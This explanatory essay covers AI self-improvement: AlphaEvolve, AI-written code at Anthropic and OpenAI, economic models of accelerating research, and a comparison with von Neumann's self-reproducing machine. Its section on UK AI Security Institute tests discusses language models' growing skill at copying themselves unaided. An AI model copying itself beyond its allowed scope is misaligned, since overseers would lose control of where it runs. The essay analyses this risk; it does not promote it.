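Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves other programs instead of itself, but some of those programs help train the language models it runs on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The process then repeats with the improved population.

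*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications of AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, an operation that language models use heavily. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication operation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out.

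This is a real but weak feedback loop. An operation that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5 percent of the total training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save only that 5 percent, and further savings would have to come from other parts of training. Faster training also does not by itself make the next model better at finding savings.

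People still decide what counts as an improvement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer must provide instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How much of AI research AI does

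Companies also use their language models to help develop the next ones. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that AI systems' scores on public tests have risen quickly. On a test of reproducing the results of published research from the original code and data, scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But such tests do not show how much AI speeds up the development of AI, so evidence of that has to come from inside the companies.

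By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Research did not speed up to match. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the bottleneck had moved to the people who review the code.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure of research and development as a whole. It estimated that Claude "led" under 1 percent of this work in February and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the measurement is not independent. The company also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI.

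These two findings are compatible. If the 26 percent refers to working time, Claude's share now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, the work would take 74 percent of the original time. The pace would then be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times the old one. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to eliminate half of the working time. The real effect could be smaller, because people must still supervise Claude's work, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

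OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $160 in July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to a more capable model. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, but it doesn't show how much faster their research goes.

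In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues asked when such feedback would be strong enough to keep research accelerating. They used the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training, or other outside inputs. Feedback alone does not meet this standard, since most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way. Full automation of research may not meet it either, if returns diminish fast enough.

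Cunningham and his colleagues tentatively estimated that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists called their choice of numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, such as data, experiments and computing power, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

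It may also be hard to tell when the feedback becomes strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes its strength with a number much like k in Fermi's reactor, with rounds of development in place of generations of neutrons. In a simplified version, an initial gain of 10 units becomes 13.3 after three rounds if the number is 1.1, and 7.3 if it is 0.9. After thirty rounds, the results are about 174 and 0.4. Early on, a company could easily mistake one case for the other, especially if it was also buying more computers or hiring more people.

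### Tests of self-replication

A program that can help design a better successor may not be able to copy itself without help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested language models on skills they would need to copy themselves unaided. In its controlled tests, the success rate rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

Success on separate skills is weaker evidence that a model can copy itself than a complete replication is. If copying required five independent steps and a model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time. Repeated attempts could raise this figure, and security measures outside the test could lower it. The results are also little evidence of whether such copies could improve.

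### Compared with von Neumann's machine

The table compares these systems with von Neumann's design. The last row describes how companies use current AI models to develop the next ones.

| System | What passes to the next version | What varies | What selects | What people and factories supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's machine | The machinery and its description | The description, through random changes | Nothing in the worked-out design | The first machine, and a grid that provides every part |
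| EURISKO | Rules and concepts | Rules, concepts and designs | Simulations, and Lenat's reviews | The first rules, the subject matter and the computer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The agent's code | Programming tasks and a fixed formula | The language model, the tasks and the computers |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | Those programs | An evaluator | The problem, usually the evaluator, and the computers |
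| AI models that help to develop the next ones | Code, data and research methods | All of these, and the trained model | Tests and the company's staff | Goals, supervision, chips and electricity |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to something von Neumann suggested in 1952, a device that would alter a machine's description in response to experience. An agent's code is changed in response to the record of a failed task. The offspring inherits the change, and the parent stays in the archive unaltered. The agent can also change the code it uses to make changes, which corresponds to changing the description of R. Judging by von Neumann's scheme, such changes would often be lethal, and about half of the new agents could no longer edit code. The programming tasks define "efficiency", which von Neumann's manuscript did not.

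Copying is far easier for these programs than for von Neumann's machine, which has to build a new constructor cell by cell. An agent's code is only text, which any computer can duplicate. The copy needs a language model to run it, so the agent passes on a description but almost none of the machinery that carries it out.

A new language model is even less like a copy. Its developers may reuse the previous model's code, data and methods, but they usually produce the new one with another round of training. The old model can help write the training code and choose the experiments without reproducing itself.

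Self-improving programs rely on existing computers much as von Neumann's machine relied on ready-made parts. Better software can do more with the same computers, but when the programs or their successors need more computers, people still have to make the chips, build the data centres and generate the electricity.
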